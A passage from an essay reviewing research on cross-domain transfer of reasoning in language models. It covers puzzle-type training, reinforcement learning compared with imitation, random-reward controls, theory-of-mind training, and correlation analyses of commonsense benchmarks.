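Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, came closest to repeating the COM2SENSE experiment with such models. They trained models separately on three types of reasoning, using puzzles that need no knowledge of the world:

- For deduction, the model gets a logical formula and has to find truth values for its variables that make the whole formula true. Logicians call this a satisfiability problem.
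- For induction, it has to continue a sequence such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110. The next number is 106, because the sequence alternates between doubling and either subtracting 4 or adding 3.
- For abduction, it gets a set of if-then formulas, some basic facts with hidden truth values, and some goals. It has to work backwards from each goal to find out whether the facts could make it true, and which truth values would do so.

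Two large teacher models, Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, wrote five worked solutions to each of 16,500 problems. Cao and colleagues then trained two smaller models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to imitate the solutions, without removing those with wrong answers. On the test problems, the Llama teacher solved 33% of deduction problems, 55% of induction problems and 16% of abduction problems, while the Qwen teacher solved 82%, 81% and 74%.

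They also compared four training methods. Full fine-tuning changes all of a student's parameters, while LoRA leaves them fixed and learns a compact correction to each weight matrix. Up-scaling inserts 12 new layers and trains only those. Upcycling gives every second layer an extra copy of one of its main processing blocks and a router that chooses between the copies. They trained 64 models, one for each combination of two teachers, two students, four methods and four training sets (one for each type of reasoning and a mixture).

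Cao and colleagues conclude that deduction transfers best and abduction worst. A count from their published accuracies gives the same ranking. On puzzles of the two types a student model hadn't trained on, deduction training raised the score in 19 of 32 cases, induction training in 15 and abduction training in 12. But the count doesn't reflect the size of the gains, and it includes many cases where the training damaged the student. For example, Qwen3 8B solved 80% of the deduction problems before training, but only 35% after full fine-tuning on the Llama teacher's deduction solutions, most of which were probably wrong.

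The most informative pairing is the Llama student with the Qwen teacher, where all three types of training clearly worked. Averaged over the four methods, its transfer matrix is:

| Trained on | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 14.0% | 32.0% | 1.7% |
| Deduction | 55.8% | 35.3% | 5.8% |
| Induction | 27.7% | 70.2% | 3.8% |
| Abduction | 36.3% | 33.1% | 39.3% |

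The transfer is asymmetric here too, but in the opposite direction. Abduction training produced 53% of the improvement on deduction, while deduction training produced 11% of the improvement on abduction. Each test had 100 problems, so gains of a few points may be noise, but the 22-point gain on deduction from abduction training isn't.

The overlap between the tasks may explain this. Both require finding truth values that satisfy a formula and giving the answer in the same structured format. The abduction task also requires a search for the relevant formulas, so a student that learns it has practised much of the deduction task, while learning deduction gives less practice at abduction. If this explanation is right, transfer depends on the operations that two puzzles share, and the names of the reasoning types predict it poorly.

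### Abduction training and abductive questions

Cao and colleagues then tested the students on five benchmarks written in ordinary language. Two of them, aNLI and WinoWhy, test common sense. The task in WinoWhy is to judge whether a reason given for the answer to a Winograd sentence is a good one. True Detective has multiple-choice mystery stories, FOLIO has logic problems about everyday subjects, and RECV has claims from Twitter and Wikipedia to check against evidence.

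They found that training on abduction was not the best preparation for two tasks that are supposed to be abductive, choosing the more likely explanation in aNLI and solving a mystery in True Detective. They call this an "Abduction Paradox". The Llama student's top score on aNLI was 79.7% after induction training and 77.4% after abduction training. With the Qwen teacher, the Qwen student reached 44.5% on True Detective after deduction training and 38.6% after abduction training.

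These are the best results from several settings. Averages over all 16 models for each type of training give a less flattering picture:

| Trained on | aNLI | WinoWhy | True Detective | All five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 77.6% | 59.8% | 34.5% | 61.9% |
| Deduction | 74.9% | 51.4% | 32.1% | 60.0% |
| Induction | 79.6% | 53.1% | 29.6% | 60.6% |
| Abduction | 78.2% | 53.5% | 30.1% | 60.4% |

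All three types of training lowered the overall average, and the differences between them are tiny. Only 30 of the 64 models had a higher average than their student had before training. Deduction ranks above induction and abduction when the best model of each type is compared, but picking the best of 16 favours the type with the most variable results. The most reliable gains came from upcycling the Qwen student, which improved its average in seven of eight cases, by up to 2.6 points.

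The largest gain that Cao and colleagues report, 14.6 points, has a similar weakness. The Llama student's WinoWhy score rose from 48.6% to 63.2% after abduction training, but WinoWhy is a yes-or-no task, so the student had started at the level of guessing. WinoWhy scores improved in only 18 of the 64 models. A few fell to around 20%, well below what guessing would give, probably because those models failed to give usable answers.

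The choice of teacher can also reverse the order. An upcycled Qwen student trained on abduction with the Llama teacher had the highest True Detective score, 47.8%. The same student and method scored 33.9% with the Qwen teacher.

The aNLI result is hard to explain if "abduction" is a single skill. The Llama student learned abduction from the Qwen teacher, reaching 39% on the puzzles, yet it averaged 72.9% on aNLI, about a point below its untrained score. Insufficient learning therefore doesn't fully explain the result. More likely, the two tasks have little in common beyond the label. Tracing formulas backwards is a mechanical search, while choosing the better story in aNLI depends on how people and objects usually behave.

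However, the experiment has only one puzzle for each type of reasoning, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether a label is bad or the puzzle is a poor example of it. Testing that would require several abductive puzzles and several deductive ones. If training on some abductive puzzles improved performance on other abductive puzzles more than on deductive ones, the label would have some support, regardless of the results on aNLI.

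### What improves whatever the training

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning instead of worked solutions. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. They started from Qwen3 4B Base, a small model that had only been pretrained. They trained four copies, each on 5,000 problems from a different domain, and tested every copy on all four domains. The mathematics test, MATH500, has 500 competition problems. The science test, GPQA, has graduate-level questions with four options, and the logic test is about islanders who each either always lie or always tell the truth.

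| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 36–42% | 8–11% | 20–22% | 2–3% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 5.9% |
| Science | 62.6% | 36.9% | 25.9% | 3.9% |
| Logic | 60.6% | 21.5% | 97.7% | 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 58.4% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.0% |

Mathematics scores improved by 18 to 26 points whichever domain the model trained on. Training on other domains produced 71% to 94% of the gain that training on mathematics did. On logic, training on other domains produced only 5% to 17% of the gain from training on logic, and on puzzles only 9% to 14% of the gain from training on puzzles.

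Yang and colleagues suggest that training on stories about liars helped with competition mathematics because pretraining had already included a great deal of mathematics, so almost any reinforcement learning could activate what the model had learned, while logic and puzzles were rarer and needed their own data. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, had found the same division with Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Mathematics, code and science benefited from training on other domains, while logic, tables and predicting a program's output needed training on their own data.

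The higher science score after mathematics training could come entirely from the model giving a valid answer more often. Guessing on GPQA would give 25%, but the model started at 8% to 11%, so it must often have failed to produce a valid choice. After the training, it still scored below 25%.

Two training domains can help or hurt each other depending on which comes last, an effect that a transfer matrix does not show. In a follow-up experiment, a model trained on science alone scored 38.3% on GPQA. Its score fell to 25.4% after further training on mathematics, but a model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8%.

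Training on other domains also seems to improve mathematics more than training on mathematics improves other domains. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compares the directions in which different domains push a model's parameters during training. The directions for mathematics and code opposed those for nearly every other domain, including each other. The paper's explanation is again pretraining, which has already given the models so much practice in both that further training only sharpens a specialised skill.

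### From mathematics to everyday questions

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those good at mathematics had not improved in other areas. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. To check whether the training method was responsible, the researchers trained Qwen3 14B Base both ways on the same mathematics problems.

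Both methods raised the model's score on MATH500, from 60.4% to 87.8% with reinforcement learning and to 85.0% with imitation. They had different effects outside mathematics. On a test of following instructions, the model started at 69.2%. Reinforcement learning left its score almost unchanged at 70.0%, while imitation lowered it to 42.3%.

One of their tests, MC-TACO, is a commonsense benchmark about time, covering facts such as that a vacation takes longer than a walk. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a different team from the 2025 study, used the same source of training problems and the same Qwen model, and added Google's Gemma 3 12B. The MC-TACO scores of the two studies don't support a simple rule:

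| Study | Model | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3 14B Base | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% or 66.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3 14B Base | 50.0% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | 76.5% | 68.1% | 67.4% |

The two imitation scores in the first row come from solutions that the teacher wrote with and without extended reasoning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved Qwen's performance on questions about time in both studies, but it worsened Gemma's. Imitation was much worse than reinforcement learning in the first study and slightly better for the same model in the second.

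Differences in untrained scores also make transfer hard to measure. Huan and colleagues measured Qwen3 14B Base at 10.7% on ACPBench, a test of reasoning about actions and plans, and at 65.4% after reinforcement learning. The 2026 study had nearly the same final score, 66.1%, but measured the untrained model at 54.3%. The apparent transfer is 55 points in one study and 12 in the other, mostly because the untrained model performed differently under the two test procedures.

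Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with the Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. A very low starting score therefore has an outsized effect. ACPBench alone accounts for about 87% of the relative gains behind the index for non-mathematical reasoning.

Some of the drop in scores after imitation training may also reflect problems with the models' output rather than lost knowledge. In the 2026 study, both models scored exactly 0% on a science test and a hallucination test after this training. A model that had lost its knowledge of science would still guess some answers correctly. On the science test, the evaluation cut answers off after 4,096 tokens (word fragments), and the models had trained on much longer solutions, so they may have run out of space before reaching an answer.

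There is still good reason to expect reinforcement learning to do less harm than imitation, because it reinforces answers the model already tends to produce, whereas imitation pulls the model towards another model's way of writing. Imitation caused broader losses in Gemma than in Qwen, and Gemma's teacher was a Qwen model.

### Theory of mind and negotiation

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) applies the test to theory of mind, the social reasoning used to work out what other people believe or want, including when they are mistaken. Sarangi and Salam used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B on three theory-of-mind benchmarks, with 900 examples from each, and kept a fourth, OpenToM, for testing only. Of the training benchmarks, HiToM has template-written stories about people moving objects between rooms, FANToM has conversations that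 people join and leave, and ExploreToM has program-generated stories designed to be difficult.

| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| HiToM | 82.9% | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 91.5% | 54.4% | 59.9% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | 85.1% | 60.0% |

Each model trained on one benchmark improved greatly on that benchmark but got worse on the other two training benchmarks. Scores on OpenToM barely changed, even for a model trained on all three benchmarks, which scored 59.4%. Because scores outside the training benchmark barely changed or fell, there is no apparent transfer that prior knowledge might explain.

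The gain disappeared when the form of the answer changed. Sarangi and Salam also asked the models to list all the characters in a FANToM conversation who knew a certain fact. The model that scored 91.5% on FANToM's two-choice questions got 40.9% of these list questions right, compared with 43.0% for the untrained model.

The strangest result is on HiToM, whose questions range from first-order ones about what a person believes to fourth-order ones about what Anne thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks Dan believes. A model trained on only the first three orders scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order questions. The untrained model scored lower on the higher orders, as a person would. Sarangi and Salam infer that the trained model relies on a pattern in the templates that becomes more reliable at higher orders. This is plausible, but they don't identify the pattern.

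Training on one social task can improve performance on another when the two are closely related. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) presents a transfer matrix for six social tasks, two of which involve haggling over a price. Training on one of these, Craigslist, raised the model's score on the other, Marketplace, from 0.174 to 0.491, roughly half of what training on Marketplace itself achieved. Training on scheduling meetings lowered the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167. Whether two tasks are both about prices therefore predicts transfer much better than whether both are social.

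### New skills and old ones

A large language model's pretraining data covers nearly all the subject matter of these benchmarks. An improvement after further training may therefore reflect a new skill, the elicitation of an existing one, or only learning where to put the answer. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), for example, a model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65% after training on a different kind of mathematics. The score before this training was low largely because the model didn't follow the template that the scoring program expected.

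Even a real change in how a model reasons need not involve a new ability. In the model proposed by Cheng and colleagues, the system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Let $\pi_0$ be the untrained model's probabilities of picking each strategy on a new problem. Write $S$ for the strategies that the training favours and $M$ for those that work on the new problem. In the limit of long training, only strategies in $S$ survive, in their old proportions, so the chance of picking one that works goes from $\pi_0(M)$ to

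$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose a model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and training shifts these to 0%, 60% and 40%. Its chance of solving a new problem rises from 20% to 40% if only C works, and falls from 50% to zero if only A works. The model has learned no new strategy. This would explain how mathematics training can help with some tasks and hurt others.

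One way to check whether training added new abilities is to give the untrained model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, training may only have made it succeed more often. On one set of competition problems, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's accuracy on a single attempt from 16% to 33%, but the share it could solve within 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. This check is useless for most commonsense benchmarks because a model can eventually guess the right option. The untrained model also got every GPQA question right at least once in 1,024 attempts, which random guessing among four options would achieve too.

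Controlling what a model sees in pretraining allows a more decisive test. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One setting was common in pretraining, while the other appeared rarely and only in its simplest problems. The models then underwent reinforcement learning on an equal mix of the two settings.

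When the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. At 1%, they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although their pretraining in that setting had only included problems with at most two. A small amount of exposure can therefore determine whether transfer occurs, and nobody can rule out such exposure in a commercial model's training data. Half of the reinforcement learning also used the rare setting, so the experiment is not a pure test of transfer. But if models fail even with that training, they should be less likely to succeed without it.

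When a model's pretraining is already fixed, researchers can use random-reward training as a control. It keeps the rest of the training the same but reinforces answers at random, so the reward contains no information about which answers are correct. Any improvement must therefore come from something other than that information.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math 7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama or OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. This may be partly because the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of them word for word, while Llama completed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain from random rewards and argued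 that such contamination makes the results unreliable.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided that problem by using newly generated arithmetic questions and copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its development. Early copies hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not with random ones. Copies from the final stage, which used more carefully chosen and task-focused text, could improve with either.

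They then came about as close as anyone has to training a model on format alone, by replacing the training questions with strings of random tokens. The model received random rewards and only a general instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and finish with a number. Its accuracy on real questions rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

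The best run overstates the usual effect of random rewards. In a related experiment, the highest score was 80.0%, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Picking the best run also requires the correct answers, which the method is supposed to do without. The results show that a large gain is possible without any correct training signal, but a fair control for a transfer matrix should use the average across runs.

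Training on partly wrong answers is a milder version of the same control. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the training answers were wrong. On problems about graphs (networks of points and links), performance deteriorated once half of the answers were wrong, as did Llama's performance in mathematics and science. Correct training answers apparently matter most when the model has little relevant prior knowledge.

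Cao and colleagues did not include such a control, but their two teachers provide a rough one. If students gained on realistic tasks by learning deduction, induction or abduction, the teacher that could solve the puzzles should have produced better students. Yet for each teacher, 15 of 32 students beat their untrained average. The highest RECV score of any model, 81.7%, came from a student that had imitated the Llama teacher's attempts at abduction, a task that teacher got right 16% of the time. The teachers also differ in style and length, so this isn't conclusive. A cleaner test would train one student on a single teacher's correct solutions and another on the same teacher's wrong ones.

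## Comparing many models without training them

If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and scores on the two should correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different abilities. Researchers can check this with existing models and no fine-tuning, which rules out the fine-tuning method as the cause of a failure. The main difficulty is that some models are better than others at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two tests correlate.

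### Agreement and separation

The idea comes from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), which sets two requirements for a test of a psychological trait. The test should agree with other measures of the same trait (convergent validity), and it should not agree too closely with measures of different traits (discriminant validity). If a test of social skill ranks people just as a vocabulary test does, it gives no reason to believe that social skill is a separate trait.

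Campbell and Fiske also pointed out that every score mixes the trait with the method of measuring it. Separating the two requires measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. The table below illustrates this with invented correlations between four tests taken by the same models. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive relationship between the scores on two tests, and 0 means no relationship.

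| | Social, multiple choice | Social, true or false | Physical, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, true or false | 0.70 | | |
| Physical, multiple choice | 0.50 | 0.30 | |
| Physical, true or false | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Tests of the same ability correlate at 0.70 even though their formats differ. Tests that share only a format correlate at 0.50, and tests that share neither correlate at 0.30. Format therefore affects the scores, but ability affects them more. If the 0.70s and 0.50s were swapped, the scores would depend more on how well a model handles a format than on its social or physical knowledge. If every correlation were 0.70, tests of the same ability would still agree, but the correlations would not show that the tests measure two different abilities.

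Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a test that fails is one of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its subtests covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states. They correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with three subtests of general mental alertness.

Trochim explains in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that few researchers have used the full design because it requires measuring every trait by every method. Existing AI benchmarks don't meet that requirement, so studies of them have to use looser comparisons.

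### Four benchmarks and eight other tasks

Gevers and Daelemans made the most direct comparison of models on common sense. They tested 23 open models from six families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Pythia and OPT), with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

The comparison tests the models on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and PIQA, and on a revised version of each. The revised versions of WinoGrande (called WinoWhat) and PIQA reword the questions. The other two remove questions, leaving about 1,500 of HellaSwag's 10,000 and 1,300 of Social IQA's 2,000.

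Gevers and Daelemans then asked whether these scores predict performance on eight other tasks that rely on unstated everyday knowledge. Three are pragmatic, meaning they concern what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words. The last column describes the correlations that remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

| Task | What it tests | Domain | Questions | Link to commonsense scores |
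|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a mistaken person believes | Social | 192 | Positive |
| SARC7 | Sarcasm | Social | About 100 | Positive, mainly for accuracy |
| CEI | A speaker's feelings | Social | 31 | None |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | Pragmatic | 201 | None |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests | Pragmatic | 121 | Some negative |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is a request | Pragmatic | 64 | None positive |
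| TRIP | Whether physical events make sense | Event and physical | About 100 | Positive |
| TimeDial | Time in everyday conversations | Event and physical | 60 | None |

The strong links are therefore largely limited to false beliefs and physical plausibility. The correlation in accuracy between an original benchmark and the eight tasks averaged between 0.28 and 0.38. A model's rank changed by about six places on average between a benchmark and a task, compared with 7.7 places if 23 models were shuffled at random. The benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to which model will do best on a given task.

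The four original benchmarks, which test ambiguous references, social situations, practical goals and story endings, agreed with each other far better. Their average correlation was about 0.92 (converted from the scale that Gevers and Daelemans report), and they ranked the models in almost the same order. This is good convergence if all four measure common sense in general, but poor discrimination if each measures a different kind.

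Revising the benchmarks didn't make them better predictors. Three of the revised versions ranked the models much as the originals had, so their predictions could hardly improve. WinoWhat changed the ranking, but its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. Removing flawed questions may still make a benchmark's score easier to interpret, but Gevers and Daelemans found no sign that it makes the score more useful for choosing a model.

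### Removing size and general quality

Large models tend to beat small ones on both commonsense benchmarks and other tasks, so a correlation between a benchmark and a task may only reflect model size. Researchers can use a partial correlation to try to remove this effect. They predict each model's two scores from its size, subtract the predictions from the actual scores, and correlate the differences. If models that score higher than predicted on the benchmark also tend to do so on the task, something besides size links the two.

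For two tests $x$ and $y$ and one control $z$, the calculation is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.70 with each other, and each correlates at 0.80 with model size. Their partial correlation, controlling for size, is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17, so size accounts for most of the apparent agreement.

Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and performance on three tests that don't target common sense: BLiMP (grammar), GPQA, and the mathematics and logic questions from MMLU-Redux. With all these controls, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task remained significant. The mathematics and logic questions also predicted performance on False Beliefs, which suggests that part of the original correlation came from general ability.

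The benchmarks may still measure something beyond general ability. The controls use up much of the information in 23 models, so a partial correlation would have to be about 0.5 to reach significance even before the correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the estimated correlations were still large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP.

Gevers and Daelemans also tried leave-one-family-out prediction, in which they fitted a formula to five of the families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth, repeating this for each family. This guards against formulas that work only because models from the same developer resemble each other. One formula used model size and the three control tests, and others added the commonsense scores.

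They measured success by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score, and negative for anything worse. For accuracy on False Beliefs, the best formula with commonsense scores reached 0.48, an improvement of 0.77. The formula without them must have scored about −0.3, so the improvement came in large part from correcting a baseline that was worse than guessing the average. On TRIP, $R^2$ rose from about 0.04 to 0.45, which is more convincing evidence that commonsense scores improve the predictions.

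Predictions for Presupposition improved modestly. For Implicature, Indirect Requests and TimeDial, the result depended on the performance measure. For CEI and SARC7, every formula did worse than predicting the average. Gevers and Daelemans treat these results as descriptive because there were only six families.

They suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP are easier to predict because they work more like the benchmarks. In both, the model must choose the option that fits a person's beliefs or a series of physical changes, and TRIP closely resembles HellaSwag and PIQA. If that is right, some of the agreement may come from similar tasks rather than a shared type of reasoning.

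### Social tests and social tasks

Gevers and Daelemans found that, overall, benchmarks correlated more weakly with tasks from their own domain than with tasks from other domains. If benchmark names describe separate abilities, Social IQA should be the best predictor of performance on social tasks, HellaSwag on tasks about events, and PIQA on tasks about physical situations.

This is less damaging than it sounds because of how they defined a match. They counted all four benchmarks as relevant to pragmatic tasks, since understanding a speaker can require any kind of everyday knowledge. By the matches they describe, 12 of the 19 same-domain pairs among the original benchmarks involve pragmatic tasks, which the benchmarks predicted badly. The overall comparison therefore partly shows that pragmatic tasks are hard to predict.

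The results for individual domains are more informative but mixed. Social IQA predicted social tasks better than it predicted other tasks, but it predicted social tasks no better than other benchmarks did. The event and physical tasks gave the clearest support for separate domains, though not on every comparison.

Small task sets add to the uncertainty. With 31 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 9 points, enough to hide a real correlation. Small size can't fully explain the lack of significant links, because Presupposition had twice as many questions as TRIP and still showed none. Campbell and Fiske's design includes each test's reliability, its agreement with a near-identical measurement, partly because a test with low reliability can't correlate strongly with other tests.

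The scoring method is another limitation. Gevers and Daelemans compared the probabilities that models gave to the answer options, rather than having the models write answers. They adjusted for length and, on some tasks, for how probable each label was without the question. This treats every model and task alike, but it may not reflect how well a model would answer in ordinary use. On Implicature, better commonsense scores sometimes went with worse performance, and it would be worth checking whether written answers show the same pattern.

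### One general factor

Commonsense benchmarks agree closely with one another, and AI benchmarks in general tend to agree too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 within categories, only somewhat higher than the 0.68 between them.

Researchers often summarise such patterns with principal component analysis. Its first component is the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If it captures most of the variation, one number per model describes the results fairly well.

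Several studies have found that a single component or factor explains most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the first component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in a recent set of scores from leading models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and one factor explained 75%. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks, whereas the figure is 40% to 60% in typical studies of human intelligence.

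These percentages depend on how many tests a study includes. If $k$ tests all correlate with each other at $r$, the first component explains

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

of the variation. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 75% for two tests but only 55% for ten. A high percentage mostly restates that the average correlation is high, and doesn't explain why.

Part of the reason is that newer models beat older ones on nearly everything, so scores on different benchmarks will correlate strongly in any set of models that covers several years. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. He also reports that its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% once models trained for extended reasoning arrived, but the later figure comes from only four models. With so few models, even random scores would give a first component of at least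 a third.

Model size is another reason that scores on different tasks correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest factor, which explained 72% of the shared variation, seemed to partly reflect size. A revised analysis that included size and rescaled the scores replaced this factor with two of similar importance, but rescaling alone had nearly the same effect. In *One Capability or Many?*, a similar rescaling made the general factor stronger, so its strength depends on analysis choices that have little to do with the models.

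A strong general factor can coexist with narrower abilities. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) separates benchmark results into finer skills, such as general language understanding and comprehension of long documents. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names its second dimension after Anthropic's Claude models, which suggests that a pattern left over after accounting for the general factor may reflect a developer's habits rather than a type of reasoning.

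Removing the general factor can also create patterns. Krakauer found that the remaining correlations among his five benchmarks were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and took this as a sign of hidden specialisation. But removing the first component from five equally correlated tests leaves an average correlation of −0.25. The remaining positive correlations are more interesting. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This grouping doesn't follow subject matter, since the two mathematics tests ended up in different groups.

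### Names and formats

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably, then compared benchmarks labelled reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation, along with a range of safety tests. Only summarisation was distinct from the other three abilities. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as they agreed with one another.

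Overall scores might hide differences on individual questions, so Desai and colleagues also tried to predict which questions each model would get right. They gave each model either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each, and compared the predictions. Separate scores improved the predictions by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Whether the paired benchmarks had the same label or different ones therefore made no useful difference.

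The method can detect a difference when there is one. When tests of refusing harmful requests were paired with tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones, the improvement was 0.062. Models that do well on one kind of test often do badly on the other, as expected if some models are more cautious than others.

Format often predicted agreement better than the label did. Desai and colleagues sorted some of the benchmarks into multiple choice, written answers checked against a fixed answer, and written answers graded by another language model. In a joint analysis, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a label (0.275 versus 0.138). When they distinguished only between model-graded and other tests, the effect of the label disappeared. The invented table would show this pattern if its 0.70s and 0.50s were swapped. The result also casts doubt on the 0.92 correlation among the commonsense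 benchmarks, because they are all multiple choice and were scored the same way.

Labels may also predict poorly because each benchmark contains a mixture of questions. *Beyond Surface Simplicity* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorted questions by the fewest pieces of knowledge a model used in correct reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B got 84.1% of the easiest third right but only 59.3% of the hardest third. The sorting was based on Llama's own reasoning, but Google's Gemma 2 also showed a gap of nearly 20 points on the same questions. If some questions in a benchmark need little reasoning and others need a lot, its overall score may not represent either kind well.

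### Shared machinery inside models

Even a strong correlation can't show whether a model uses the same internal process for two tasks. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for a process shared by theory of mind and pragmatics. The two seem related because understanding an ironic remark, for example, often requires working out what the speaker believes.

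The comparison began with scores from 48 open models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatic ones. The models' average accuracy on the two groups of datasets correlated at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatic scores better than general language tests did, after controlling for model size and whether developers had fine-tuned the model. The language tests covered grammar and whether one sentence follows from another, so they were a narrow control for general ability.

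For 20 of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues then searched for units (individual values in a model's internal state) that respond to other people's thoughts. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, so he will look in the wrong place. A comparison story has a printed bus schedule that is out of date. Both contain false information, but only Tom's story involves a false belief. The researchers set up to 1% of the units to zero, choosing those whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units whose activity differed least.

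| Effect on performance | Theory of mind | Pragmatics | General language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from switching off the selected units | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.13 (uncertain) |
| Extra loss compared with switching off the other units | 0.06 | 0.07 | – |

The figures are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. Switching off the selected units damaged both abilities more than switching off the comparison units did, which is direct evidence that the two abilities share some mechanisms. But the extra damage was small, and subtracting it from the total suggests that switching off the comparison units would have caused about three-quarters of the loss.

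It is also unclear how specific the selected units are to social reasoning. Switching them off hurt performance less on general language tests than on pragmatics tests, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out an equal effect. It also hurt performance on tracking objects as they change, a skill that stories about moved keys require. The results also depended on which stories were used to find the units. Stories about false beliefs and economic games produced most of the effect, while stories about irony and deceit, which seem closest to pragmatics, did not produce the extra drop in performance. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems fair.

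### When scores and training disagree

Gevers and Daelemans's comparison and Kejriwal and Shen's transfer matrix both include HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQA, but their results look contradictory. In the comparison, scores on the three benchmarks correlate almost perfectly across models. In the transfer matrix, however, a RoBERTa model trained on one of the benchmarks did much worse on the other two than models trained on those benchmarks.

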